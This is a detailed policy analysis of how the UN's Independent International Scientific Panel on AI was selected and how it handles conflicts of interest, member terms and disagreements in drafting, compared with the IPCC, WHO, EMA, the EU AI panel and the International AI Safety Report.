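The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN sought expertise in fields from robotics to international law, excluded its own employees and offered no pay. Applicants filled in a form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat.

Some applicants may have needed approval from their own institutions first. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications*, from Algeria, told researchers to submit their files to their home institution by 20 October for a "national validation step" before applying to the UN. The UN's call did not require this. The step may have been a courtesy, but a state could use a similar one to block an application without the UN ever knowing about it.

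ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office then reviewed the candidates. Guterres called this an "independent review", but when he presented the list he also said that the same three bodies would provide staff for the panel's secretariat (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Governments had struck the names of these bodies from the draft resolution, but they still ended up helping to choose the panel and staffing it.

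Guterres submitted his 40 names on 4 February 2026. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists that global reputation in AI came first and that geography and gender also played a part, according to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). The FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the criteria and the totals, but not how the reviewers scored people, how long their shortlist was or how many of the 40 had been nominated by a government. On these points, the American complaint that the selection was "nontransparent" has some merit.

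On 12 February, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had asked for the recorded vote because it opposed the panel itself. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The UN's account does not explain Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. The other 72 of the 193 member states cast no recorded vote, so about three-fifths of the membership explicitly backed the appointments.

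Ukraine supported the panel and joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. This overstates his job. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, not as head of the bank. But he also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, so Ukraine's broader point about his ties to the state is fair.

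Other members would also fail the same test. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The resolution excludes UN employees but not people who work for governments or companies, so Neznamov's posts did not disqualify him. Excluding everyone with a state post would deprive the panel of some well-informed people, and excluding only Neznamov, who is Russian, would make it look biased toward the West. A narrower rule could exclude anyone who sets AI policy for a government or speaks on its behalf. Whether that would affect Neznamov or Matsuo depends on how much power their committees have.

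Governments voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't oppose Neznamov without withholding its support from the other 39. Voting on the whole list is probably the right system. In 40 separate votes, the members from Israel, Iran, Russia and the United States would all have faced organised opposition, and only uncontroversial candidates would have been elected. Objections would be more useful earlier, but governments had only eight days between the list and the vote. If the Secretary-General published a shortlist a month ahead, anyone could raise a problem with a candidate while there was still time to consider a replacement.

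### Who the forty are

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities. By UN regional group, 15 members are nationals of Western states (a group that includes Israel and Türkiye and, in this count, the United States), 10 of Asia-Pacific states, 8 of African states, 4 of Latin American and Caribbean states and 3 of Eastern European states. The Western group has roughly one panel member for every two countries, while Latin America and the Caribbean has one for every eight.

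The balance looks worse when members are counted by where they work. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found that more than half work in Europe or North America. Nine are in the United States, four in Britain and only three in Africa, one of whom leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Kherroubi Garcia reasonably thinks that emigrants are still Senegalese or Nigerian, and that moving gives them valuable experience. But a professor at Princeton is less likely than one in Dakar to know how Senegalese clinics currently use chatbots.

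The resolution's main safeguard against domination by a few countries or employers is a cap of two members per nationality or affiliation. China, Germany and the United States have reached it. Without the cap, selection on reputation alone would probably have given Americans many more seats, since so much of the field works in the United States. But the cap applies to nationality, not place of work, so seven people of other nationalities can work in the United States alongside the two Americans. The limit on affiliations stops any one employer from forming a bloc. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, and no company has more than one. However, there is no limit per industry, so four technology companies can have a member each.

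Roughly two-thirds of the 40 members work mainly at universities, judging by their official biographies. Seven hold senior posts in companies. Four of these seven, whom Oweke counted in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, work for the large American technology firms Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The other three are at Sberbank, Multiverse Computing and a small firm called CoastGIS. Three of the academics have also founded or co-founded firms. None of the biographies mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU's eligibility rule would have barred the employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft from serving.

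### Balance and depth

The usual objection to geographic balance is that it reduces a panel's expertise. A panel that gives the United States and China two seats each is bound to leave out many of the people who best understand the most advanced models. This matters most for a subject like loss of control, which few people anywhere have studied seriously.

With 65 applicants per seat, though, the UN could usually find a strong candidate in any region. The panel loses expertise mainly at the very top, where the third-best American might know more about testing frontier models than anyone from a country with an open seat. On some other subjects, such as how well models work in African languages, the person from elsewhere knows more. A panel full of frontier specialists would lack expertise in most of the seven domains it has to cover.

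Kherroubi Garcia found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering on the panel, with two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. He counted no economists, though Leslie Teo used to be chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. That is little economics expertise for a panel that has to assess AI's effects on jobs and wages.

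Because the UN Panel may consult outsiders, it can keep a broad membership and still call on a dozen specialists for a brief on cyberattacks. But the UN General Assembly's resolution requires only candidates and members to disclose their interests. A panel that relies heavily on consultants should name them and ask about their interests too, because a company could otherwise have more influence through an unnamed adviser than through a member.

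### What personal capacity means

All 40 members serve "in their personal capacity", a phrase that the resolution doesn't define. The nearest thing to a legal definition is in older UN rules on "experts on mission", who work for the UN without being on its staff. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, states may not arrest or detain such experts during a mission, and no one may take them to court for what they say or write as part of the work, even after it ends. The protection is for the UN's benefit rather than the expert's, and the Secretary-General can waive it. Under rules that the General Assembly adopted in 2002, experts must also promise in writing not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source outside the UN.

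Panel members seem to fit this category, but neither resolution 79/325 nor the panel's FAQ mentions it. The UN could settle this with a letter to each member. Even then, the promise would cover only instructions from outside the UN, and the panel is supposed to be independent of the UN as well.

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes a disclaimer that it doesn't give the official views of the governments or organisations its members belong to. A ministry therefore can't treat its employee's signature as its own consent, and other governments can't blame the ministry for the findings. Guterres asked for independence from every institution, which is harder to achieve because the post is unpaid. Members depend on a salary from somewhere else, usually from an employer who lets them take the time.

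Serving in a personal capacity protects some members less than others, depending on what their employer or the state can do to them. Suppose a civil servant in a digital ministry joins the panel, and its draft includes a finding that her country's safety tests miss most dangerous behaviour. Her minister can't lawfully tell her to oppose the finding if she has signed the promise. But he can influence her next promotion, and her terms of employment may forbid her to criticise policy in public. She would be safer if the ministry agreed in writing, before her appointment, that she needs no clearance for panel work. A sponsor could require such a letter for every government employee it appoints.

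A company employee has a similar problem and may also be bound by confidentiality. At an event in New York on 21 September, a journalist asked panel members about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes the reply of Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer would presumably be happy with that answer, especially as an engineer who left the company in July had given a warning similar to the former Anthropic employee's. But the answer isn't evidence that Google influenced her, because Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for an AI developer, also called for a calmer discussion there. A harder test of her independence would be a finding that one of Google's own models was unsafe, particularly if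 she knew of unpublished results that her contract stopped her from sharing.

On paper, the convention offers most to an academic from a state that punishes dissent, and there is a precedent. In 1985 a UN human rights body asked one of its members, the Romanian Dumitru Mazilu, to write a report on human rights and youth. Romania's government then prevented him from travelling to Geneva to present it. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that he was an expert on mission and that the convention protected him even against his own country. The ruling did little for him at the time, because he had already been unable to leave Romania for more than two years and the government fell a week later for other reasons. The convention also does nothing about subtler penalties, such as a lost research grant or trouble for a relative.

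Two features of the UN Panel may help such a member more than the convention does. The July report doesn't attribute sentences to individuals, and no member has to endorse every point, so someone under pressure at home can say that a particular finding wasn't theirs. There are good reasons to publish records of the panel's deliberations, as Tucker and colleagues want, but the records should leave out names, or the most exposed members will stop talking. Working abroad can also help, because it makes some members harder for the governments of their countries of citizenship to pressure, though emigration makes the panel less representative by residence.

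### Turnover and memory

All 40 terms began on 12 February 2026 and end on 11 February 2029. The resolution doesn't stagger them or specify whether members may serve again. If the Assembly appointed 40 new people in 2029, none of them would have written a report for the panel before, and they would have to rely on the secretariat for knowledge of its earlier work.

Staggered terms would fix most of this. If about a third of the seats came up each year, 26 or 27 experienced members would remain at every change, and newcomers could learn from them. The first members could draw lots for terms of two, three and four years. The panel also needs new people because the field moves fast, and an authority on language models in 2025 may not know much about whatever matters in 2029.

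For a panel meant to be independent of its sponsor, a single term of perhaps four or five years, with staggered starts, is probably better than shorter renewable terms. The EU panel's two-year terms are renewable, which also helps preserve institutional memory, but an expert who wants another term has a reason not to embarrass the Commission in the months before it decides. The case for renewal is stronger for the EU panel because a regulator needs advisers who remember earlier cases.

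### The same people on several panels

Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Britain chose him for the first role, and the Panel's members elected him to the second, under a rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. According to the UK government, he was already a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General. Guterres therefore put one of his own advisers on the list, though leaving out one of the world's most cited computer scientists would have been odd.

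The same few people and organisations keep turning up in these bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, a UN Panel member from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is also a named author of the 2026 safety report. CSIRO supplied Australia's first nominee to the safety report and employs the Australian on the UN Panel. In July, the ITU, which had helped to review the panel's candidates, convened a separate AI commission. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs the commission, according to Common Dreams, and the company's chief scientist sits on the UN Panel. The commission became public months after the panel's appointments, so it doesn't show that Salesforce influenced them.

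Some overlap in membership between panels is useful. Bengio had already led a large international assessment when the UN Panel had to write its first report in a hurry, so he could warn colleagues about mistakes he had made. Panels that know each other's work are also less likely to spend months duplicating a review or to use the same term in different senses.

The overlap makes agreement between the panels weaker confirmation of their findings. It also lets one person's view of what matters shape both agendas, and an attack on Bengio's reputation would damage both panels. None of this requires bad faith on his part. A rule that nobody may chair two international AI assessments at once would address most of these problems, and he could still contribute to the second as an ordinary member. Few people had his experience in 2026, so the rule would have made it hard to find another chair, but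 this should get easier as more people learn the job.

### Signs of a captured selection

An outsider can't see why a sponsor preferred one candidate to another, but several patterns are visible from public records:

- Members who never applied. If a sponsor runs an open call and then fills seats from outside it, the call was decoration. The UN says all 40 came from the applicants.
- A call that stays open for only a few days, or asks for an oddly specific combination of skills. The UN's five weeks and broad list of fields look fine on this score.
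- Reviewers with a stake in the result. The UN does badly here, because the bodies that reviewed candidates also staff the secretariat.
- A panel that looks diverse by passport but not by workplace, employer or discipline.
- No member who has ever publicly disagreed with the sponsor on the subject, although well-known critics applied.
- Reappointments that go to quiet members and pass over those who recorded dissents. Nobody can check this for the UN Panel before 2029.

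The most useful figure would be the success rate of government nominees. Suppose, for illustration, that governments had backed 200 of the UN's 2,600 applicants and that 30 of the 40 members came from those 200. A nominee would then have had a 15% chance of a seat and everyone else about 0.4%, so the open call would have given applicants without government backing little real chance. A gap like this might mean that governments nominated the best people, and the resolution does ask for "due consideration" of their candidates. Checking whether the nominees were stronger would require comparing their records with those of shortlisted applicants who had no government backing. The UN could publish how many applicants governments nominated, and how many of those were selected, without naming anyone who was turned down.

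## Handling members' conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could affect a member's impartiality. Having one isn't misconduct. An employee of an AI company may judge her employer's safety tests fairly, but readers can't tell whether she has, and their doubts can discredit the report. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers the study panels of a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias may undermine a report "however competent a panel may be".

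AI panels have more of these conflicts than most expert panels because so much of the field's expertise, computing power and money belongs to the companies they assess. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, estimated that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. According to the July report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

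Sponsors can't avoid conflicts of interest by appointing only professors. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked at AI faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

The UN Panel has both kinds of member. Four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms, and Oweke notes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. At least one of the four has a job that overlaps closely with the panel's subject. The United Nations describes Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, as leading research on the "alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI".

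### Do financial ties change what experts conclude?

Nobody seems to have measured how conflicts of interest affect AI panels. The best evidence comes from medicine, where governments have kept records of experts' interests and votes for decades. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. She compared the financial interests reported by 1,379 committee members with the 15,739 votes they cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

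The odds of voting for the company seeking approval were 1.49 times as high for members whose only tie was to that company as for members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with such a tie would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board of that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear difference from members with no ties.

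These are correlations. A company may invite someone onto its advisory board because he already thinks well of its drugs, in which case he would have voted for them anyway. The correlation would still matter to a sponsor choosing a panel, because the sponsor wants to know how members are likely to lean, whatever the cause.

A job at one AI company is an exclusive tie, and probably a stronger one than a seat on a drug company's advisory board. Someone who consults for five AI companies looks more like Pham-Kanter's members with ties to competing drug makers. However, her result may not carry over to a panel that assesses a whole industry. Rival drug makers want opposite votes on a drug, so a member with ties to both has conflicting incentives. Rival AI companies may all want the same finding, for example that voluntary safety testing works well, in which case ties to five of them wouldn't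 cancel out.

### From declaration to recusal

A panel that takes conflicts seriously has members declare their interests, has someone else assess those interests, restricts what members with conflicts may do, publishes the result and keeps it up to date. Each step can fail even if the others work.

The declaration should be a list of facts, because people are poor judges of their own impartiality. On a form published by EFSA (2026), the EU's food safety agency, an expert declares consultancy, research funding, intellectual property and memberships category by category, and also answers for close family. The expert says whether these interests amount to a conflict only at the end. UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325 is weaker because it requires "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", which leaves the candidate to decide what counts as one. A candidate who sincerely believes that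 her shares in a chip maker don't affect her judgement could leave them out.

A disclosure form also needs to cover past jobs. Jian Wang, a member from China, founded Alibaba's cloud business and has directed a research laboratory since 2023. If the panel asked only about current jobs, it would learn about the laboratory but not about Alibaba. He may no longer have any interest in the company, but a question about jobs in the last few years and any shares still held would show whether he does.

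Someone other than the member then has to judge the interests. Fellow members understand the subject best, but they have to work with the person for three years and may not want to offend her. Staff would find judging her less awkward, but at the UN they belong to offices with policy interests of their own. A small committee with at least one outsider is probably the safest choice. It would help if the outsider had legal training, because many of the difficult questions are about contracts.

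If the committee finds a conflict, the usual remedy is recusal, where the member withdraws from any discussion, text or decision that involves the interest. A sensible rule would be that a member stays out if the conclusion would make her employer's products or practices look noticeably better or worse. If a Google DeepMind employee had to leave whenever Google's business came up, she could hardly take part in a report on AI. But if she only had to avoid sentences that name Google, she could still write the paragraph explaining why tests of the kind Google uses are reliable. A panel with several company employees that recorded no recusals for years would be either avoiding the companies as a subject or ignoring its own rule.

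Publishing members' interests lets outsiders notice what a member forgot or hid. A dispute at the World Health Organization (WHO) shows what can happen when interests aren't published. In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (BMJ, June 2010), Cohen and Carter reported that three scientists who had helped prepare the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic influenza had also done paid work for Roche or GlaxoSmithKline. Both companies made antiviral drugs for influenza. The guidance encouraged governments to consider stockpiling such drugs, and governments later spent very large sums on them. The WHO hadn't published the scientists' ties to the companies. It had also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring a pandemic in 2009, saying this protected them from outside pressure.

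Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, replied that commercial interests had played no part in her decisions. In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but faulted the organisation for not disclosing possible conflicts openly and quickly enough. The payments may not have changed the scientists' advice. But because the public first learned of the ties from journalists, after governments had spent the money, the WHO had to defend the experts' honesty and the quality of its advice at the same time.

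Publishing members' conflicts of interest isn't enough on its own and may even do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had a much better look, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

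Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to make up for the discount they expected from guessers, and partly because disclosure made them feel freer to mislead. The effect could be much smaller on a real panel, because the experiment used students playing for a few dollars with strangers, while scientists have reputations to protect and colleagues who can check the evidence. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to let members write whatever they like once they have declared their employers. Readers of a long report, like the guessers, know that they should discount something but not how much.

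Declarations also go out of date. The UK government's *CST register of members' interests*, which covers a council that advises the prime minister on science, gives the date each member's entry was last reviewed. In one version, a venture capital partner's entry was last reviewed in January 2021 and a professor's in June 2024. An old entry may still be accurate, but readers can see from the date that they should check. In AI, where researchers often move between universities and companies, a yearly review is too slow on its own. Members should also have to report a new job, grant or shareholding within a few weeks, and report job talks with an AI company as soon as they become serious.

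### Five sets of rules

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates for the UN Panel to disclose conflicts of interest as part of their nomination and, if appointed, "on an ongoing basis". It does not specify who reads the disclosures, what happens to a member with a conflict, or whether the public is told. The Panel has to settle these questions in its own rules of procedure.

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review recommended one the year before. Authors and senior officials fill in confidential disclosure forms. Elected scientists review the authors' forms, and a standing committee oversees the system. Someone with a conflict has to resolve it or step aside. The IPCC can make an exception for a person whose contribution is unique and whose conflict it can manage, but it then has to make the conflict public. Confidentiality presumably makes people answer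 more candidly, but it also means outsiders have to trust the reviewers.

At the WHO, experts declare their interests from the past four years, and staff decide whether each may take part fully, partly or not at all. The organisation discloses relevant interests to the other participants and in the meeting report. This is more open than the IPCC's system, but staff judge the interests of experts they may badly want at the meeting.

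The European Medicines Agency is the most open of the five. It publishes every expert's declaration in a searchable database and grades each one from 1 (no interests) to 3 (direct interests, such as shares in a drug company). Restrictions depend on the kind of interest, how recent it is and what the expert would be doing. Current employees of drug companies can't take part in the agency's assessments. The grades make decisions more consistent and let outsiders check them. The agency needs permanent staff to run this system for thousands of experts, but a panel of 40 could run it with a spreadsheet.

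The EU's AI panel has the strictest entry rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Experts therefore can't work for a provider or have a contract with one while serving, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The recital reproduced by Springlex (2025) adds that experts should publicly declare their interests and their commitment to act in the public interest. Besides excluding experts with ties to providers, the AI Office must "actively manage" potential conflicts under *Article 68* of the AI Act.

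Read literally, the test could cover any contract, from a consultancy to a chatbot subscription, though the Commission presumably doesn't count subscriptions. Yet someone who resigned from an AI company the week before applying and kept her shares would seem to pass if she declared them, even though shares in a company can be worth far more than a small consulting contract with it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and that the final version narrowed this to independence from providers. The narrower test is easier to apply, since almost everyone who knows the subject has some interest in it, but the AI Office still has to deal with experts' shares in AI companies.

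The differences are easiest to see when a panel wants a safety-testing expert who works for an AI laboratory to draft the chapter that assesses her own laboratory's tests.

| Rules | What would probably happen | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | She discloses her job, and the panel decides for itself whether she drafts the chapter | Her employer, from the list of members |
| IPCC | Reviewers give the chapter to someone else, unless nobody else could write it | Nothing, unless the IPCC makes an exception |
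| World Health Organization | Staff keep her out of the drafting but may ask her for information | Her interest, if she takes part |
| European Medicines Agency | She can't help with the assessment, though the agency may question her as a witness | The declarations of the experts who do the work |
| EU AI panel | She can't be a member | The declarations of the experts who do the work |

Only the UN's rules leave open whether she may write the chapter, and there seems to be no good reason to let her, since she would be judging her colleagues' work and perhaps her own. But she may be the only person available who knows that the laboratory ran a test twice and published the better result. The panel should put its questions to her in writing, have someone else draft the chapter, let her correct factual errors in the draft, and keep a record of her corrections. She should leave the room while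 the others decide how reliable the tests are. This would preserve most of what she can contribute, though her employment contract may forbid her to say some of it.

It is harder to tell which outcome would benefit her colleague on the panel who works for a rival laboratory. He gains if the chapter is harsh, unless his own laboratory uses the same tests, in which case he gains if it's mild. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faced a similar problem in September 2026 with its brief on the Hugging Face incident, which involved agents that OpenAI was evaluating. No member lists a job at OpenAI, but the panel includes employees of Microsoft, which owns a large stake in the company, and of Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with it. The panel's press release calls the members "40 independent experts" and doesn't mention any declared interest or recusal. The employees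 of these three firms may have had nothing to do with the brief, or the other members may have discussed their interests and found them too remote to matter. The panel could have explained which in two sentences of the brief.

### Checking each drafting team

Company employees can make up a larger share of a chapter's drafting team than of the whole panel. Four employees on a panel of 40 are 10% of its members, but if two of them join a drafting team of six, they are 33% of the people who decide what the chapter says.

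This can happen by accident. If the panel drew a team of six at random, the team would have a 10% chance of including at least two of the four company employees. If the panel drew a separate team this way for each of the seven domains in its report, and members could serve on more than one, the chance that at least one team included two or more of them would be about 52%. In practice, people join the chapter they know most about, so the company employees are likely to gather in the chapters on frontier models and safety testing, where their employers have the most at stake.

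The share of company employees on a writing team isn't a very good measure of their influence, because the person who writes the first draft chooses the structure and the studies, and everyone else reacts to that. One company employee as lead drafter may have more influence than two who send comments. So a rule needs both a limit on numbers (say, no more than one in a team of six) and a ban on leading a chapter that assesses one's own employer.

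Members of the EU's panel can't work for providers, but the chair and secretariat should still consider possible conflicts of interest whenever they pick a rapporteur and contributors for a task, according to the recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an Oxford plan by Morse and colleagues, would allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group. Three people are at most 20% of a group of 15 to 20, but they would be half of a six-person drafting team if they all joined it. The limit should therefore apply to whichever group drafts the text.

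### Strong opinions and other non-financial interests

Financial interests are the easiest to list, but other interests also affect judgement. Some experts have spent years publicly arguing for one side of a question the panel must assess. Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he has warned many times since about the loss of human control. Other members have publicly played down such fears.

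The IPCC's policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A member has a conflict if she holds an interest from which she could gain, and a bias if she holds a strong view from which she gains nothing. The policy's remedy for bias is to put people with different views on the same team. This seems right, because a panel that recused everybody with a firm opinion on loss of control would lose most of the people who have studied the subject and leave the assessment to those who hadn't thought about it much.

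An opinion and an interest often come together. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop AI systems meant to be safer than today's agents. A finding that current training methods are dangerous supports the case for LawZero's work and could help it raise money. The September brief contains a finding much like that, and he is the first person quoted in the press release. He probably founded LawZero because he already held this view, so his role there is a poor reason to doubt his sincerity. But the role is a professional interest in the resolution's sense and should be declared, as should Nickel's job at Meta. A professor whose benchmark the panel relies on should also declare that interest, and shouldn't lead the section evaluating the benchmark.

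A report's wording alone doesn't show whether a member's interests influenced it. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and so obscures who is accountable. If he is right, the definition is convenient for companies. But people who worry about AI escaping human control also tend to describe it as something that acts by itself, and so do many computer scientists who have no stake in the companies or in that worry. Salvaggio also points out that the wording builds on earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU AI Act.

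Sponsors already ask about some non-financial interests. The WHO's form covers positions an expert has defended publicly, and the British science council's register records political activity, such as membership of the Labour Party. For the UN Panel, ties to governments matter at least as much. When Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, a published form with a section on government posts would have given the Assembly some facts to discuss. The form would also have applied equally to members from every other country.

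### Exclude or manage

On 8 July 2026, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared it with the medicines agency, the WHO and the IPCC, and argued that a body so worried about the concentration of power in AI should follow the medicines agency's example, with itemised declarations for each member. Because disclosure alone is not enough, they also want a standing conflict-of-interest committee, recusal rules and attention to balance in author teams.

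They propose managing conflicts rather than removing panel members. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted the EU to go further. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan told the Commission that AI companies had invested so heavily in academia and think tanks that managing conflicts on the EU panel would be impossible. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." They suggested that if the Commission couldn't find enough experts without conflicts, it could consider those with conflicts for the AI Act's separate advisory forum instead.

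There is a strong legal argument for managing panel members' conflicts of interest. The EU panel helps to enforce a law, and a company that dislikes a decision can go to court and challenge the impartiality of the experts behind it. In March 2024, the EU's top court sided with a drug company that had questioned the impartiality of experts consulted by the EU's medicines agency. Panel members may also examine documents from AI providers, and no company would want to hand these to a competitor's employee.

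The argument against excluding people who work at AI companies is that the panel would lose knowledge of the most advanced systems. These people know which safety tests are informal, how often safeguards fail and what the next model can already do, while a professor may learn some of this a year later. Without them, a panel could write a careful report on systems that are no longer in use.

Excluding company employees does deprive a panel of some expertise, but less than it first seems. An employee's confidentiality agreement usually covers the most valuable things she knows, so the panel would get her general judgement and little of the evidence. A panel can also hear from people in companies without giving them a vote on the findings. Morse and colleagues proposed an industry advisory council for the UN Panel, alongside one for civil society, and the UN Panel may already consult outside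 experts informally. The Commission filled all 60 seats on the EU panel under a rule that excludes providers' employees, which shows that a sponsor can find plenty of qualified people elsewhere, though not how much they know about unreleased models. It probably helps that the EU pays its experts for tasks the AI Office requests, whereas UN Panel members are unpaid.

Membership does have advantages over consultation. A member hears the whole discussion and can correct a mistake before others build on it, while an outside expert answers only the questions the panel thinks to ask. Employees who sit on a panel may also persuade their companies to take it seriously. On balance, excluding company employees is clearly right for the EU panel. It would probably also be right for the UN Panel when the Assembly appoints new members for 2029, with company experts moving to a named advisory group. Removing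 current members halfway through their terms would be unfair because they followed the rules they were given, so the UN Panel needs recusal and balanced drafting teams until the new appointments.

A panel also needs to publish its members' declarations of interest. The UN's list of members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as it stood on 21 September 2026, gave their jobs and honours but no interests. The panel says in its FAQ that disclosure "helps to ensure" impartial advice, but not who receives the disclosures or what they do with them. On 25 September, Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his investigation into the panel's links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the declarations had been online, readers could have compared his allegations with what the members had disclosed.

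Publishing members' conflicts should take little work, because the resolution already required all 40 to disclose them when they were nominated. The main objection is privacy. Details about relatives could endanger a member from a repressive state, and nobody needs to know the exact size of a shareholding. The panel could give shareholdings in broad bands, leave out relatives' names, and note wherever it has withheld something and who approved that.

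## Turning evidence into findings when members disagree

A panel's report goes through roughly the same stages whoever pays for it. Someone chooses the topics, a team writes a draft, the members argue about what the evidence shows, outsiders comment, and someone deals with mistakes after publication. Members need to know who settles disagreements at each stage, and the report needs to show readers when members disagreed.

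### Who has the last word

When contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagree, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, nearly always decides. Under the principles and procedures that the UK government published in February 2024, he has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. The secretariat recruits the writers and advises him on whom to choose. He and the secretariat try to bring the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel to agreement, and if they fail, he decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers have no equivalent right, so a researcher who thinks the chair has got her own chapter wrong can only try to persuade him.

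These procedures applied only to the first report, and anyone producing another was supposed to review them first. According to the UK government (2025), the chair and the advisory panel agreed to them. The government's notice records no revision for the second edition, and the only change it lists up to July 2025 is a new list of advisers.

In that second edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team he led "jointly had full discretion" over the content, but that he has ultimate responsibility for it. The two statements are compatible as long as he and the team agree. Planning began in February 2025, and the report came out in February 2026. After consulting widely, the team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Outside specialists read early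 drafts. The full draft then went to the advisory panel, as well as a group of senior researchers, 18 companies and 30 civil-society organisations, and the writers took up comments "where appropriate".

The companies asked to review the report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Asking them makes sense because they can spot errors about their own systems that nobody else would notice. But readers should be able to see what changes the companies requested and which were made. The IPCC publishes its review comments with the authors' replies, and Bengio and colleagues mention nothing similar in their account of the process. Some of the outside reviewers also have ties to the writing team or the industry. Five of the 30 civil-society organisations have someone on the writing team, and another, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

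The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had the final say over its first report. In it, they confirm that they are UN "experts on mission", who have each promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. In the three months after their first meeting in March 2026, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, almost one every working day. They don't explain how they settled disagreements or whether anyone outside the panel and its secretariat read the draft. They describe the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that they did little of it beforehand.

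| Stage | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel's first report |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The chair, after consultation | The members, by a method they haven't published |
| Drafting | Writers chosen by the chair | The members, with three drafters from the UN University |
| Evidence | The writers, who may use work without peer review | The members, without published criteria |
| Disputes | The chair; government nominees may record a dissent | The members, by "broad consensus", without a published threshold |
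| Outside review | Four groups of reviewers; the writers decide what to accept | None described |
| Correction | No procedure in the 2024 rules | A promise to update, without a procedure |

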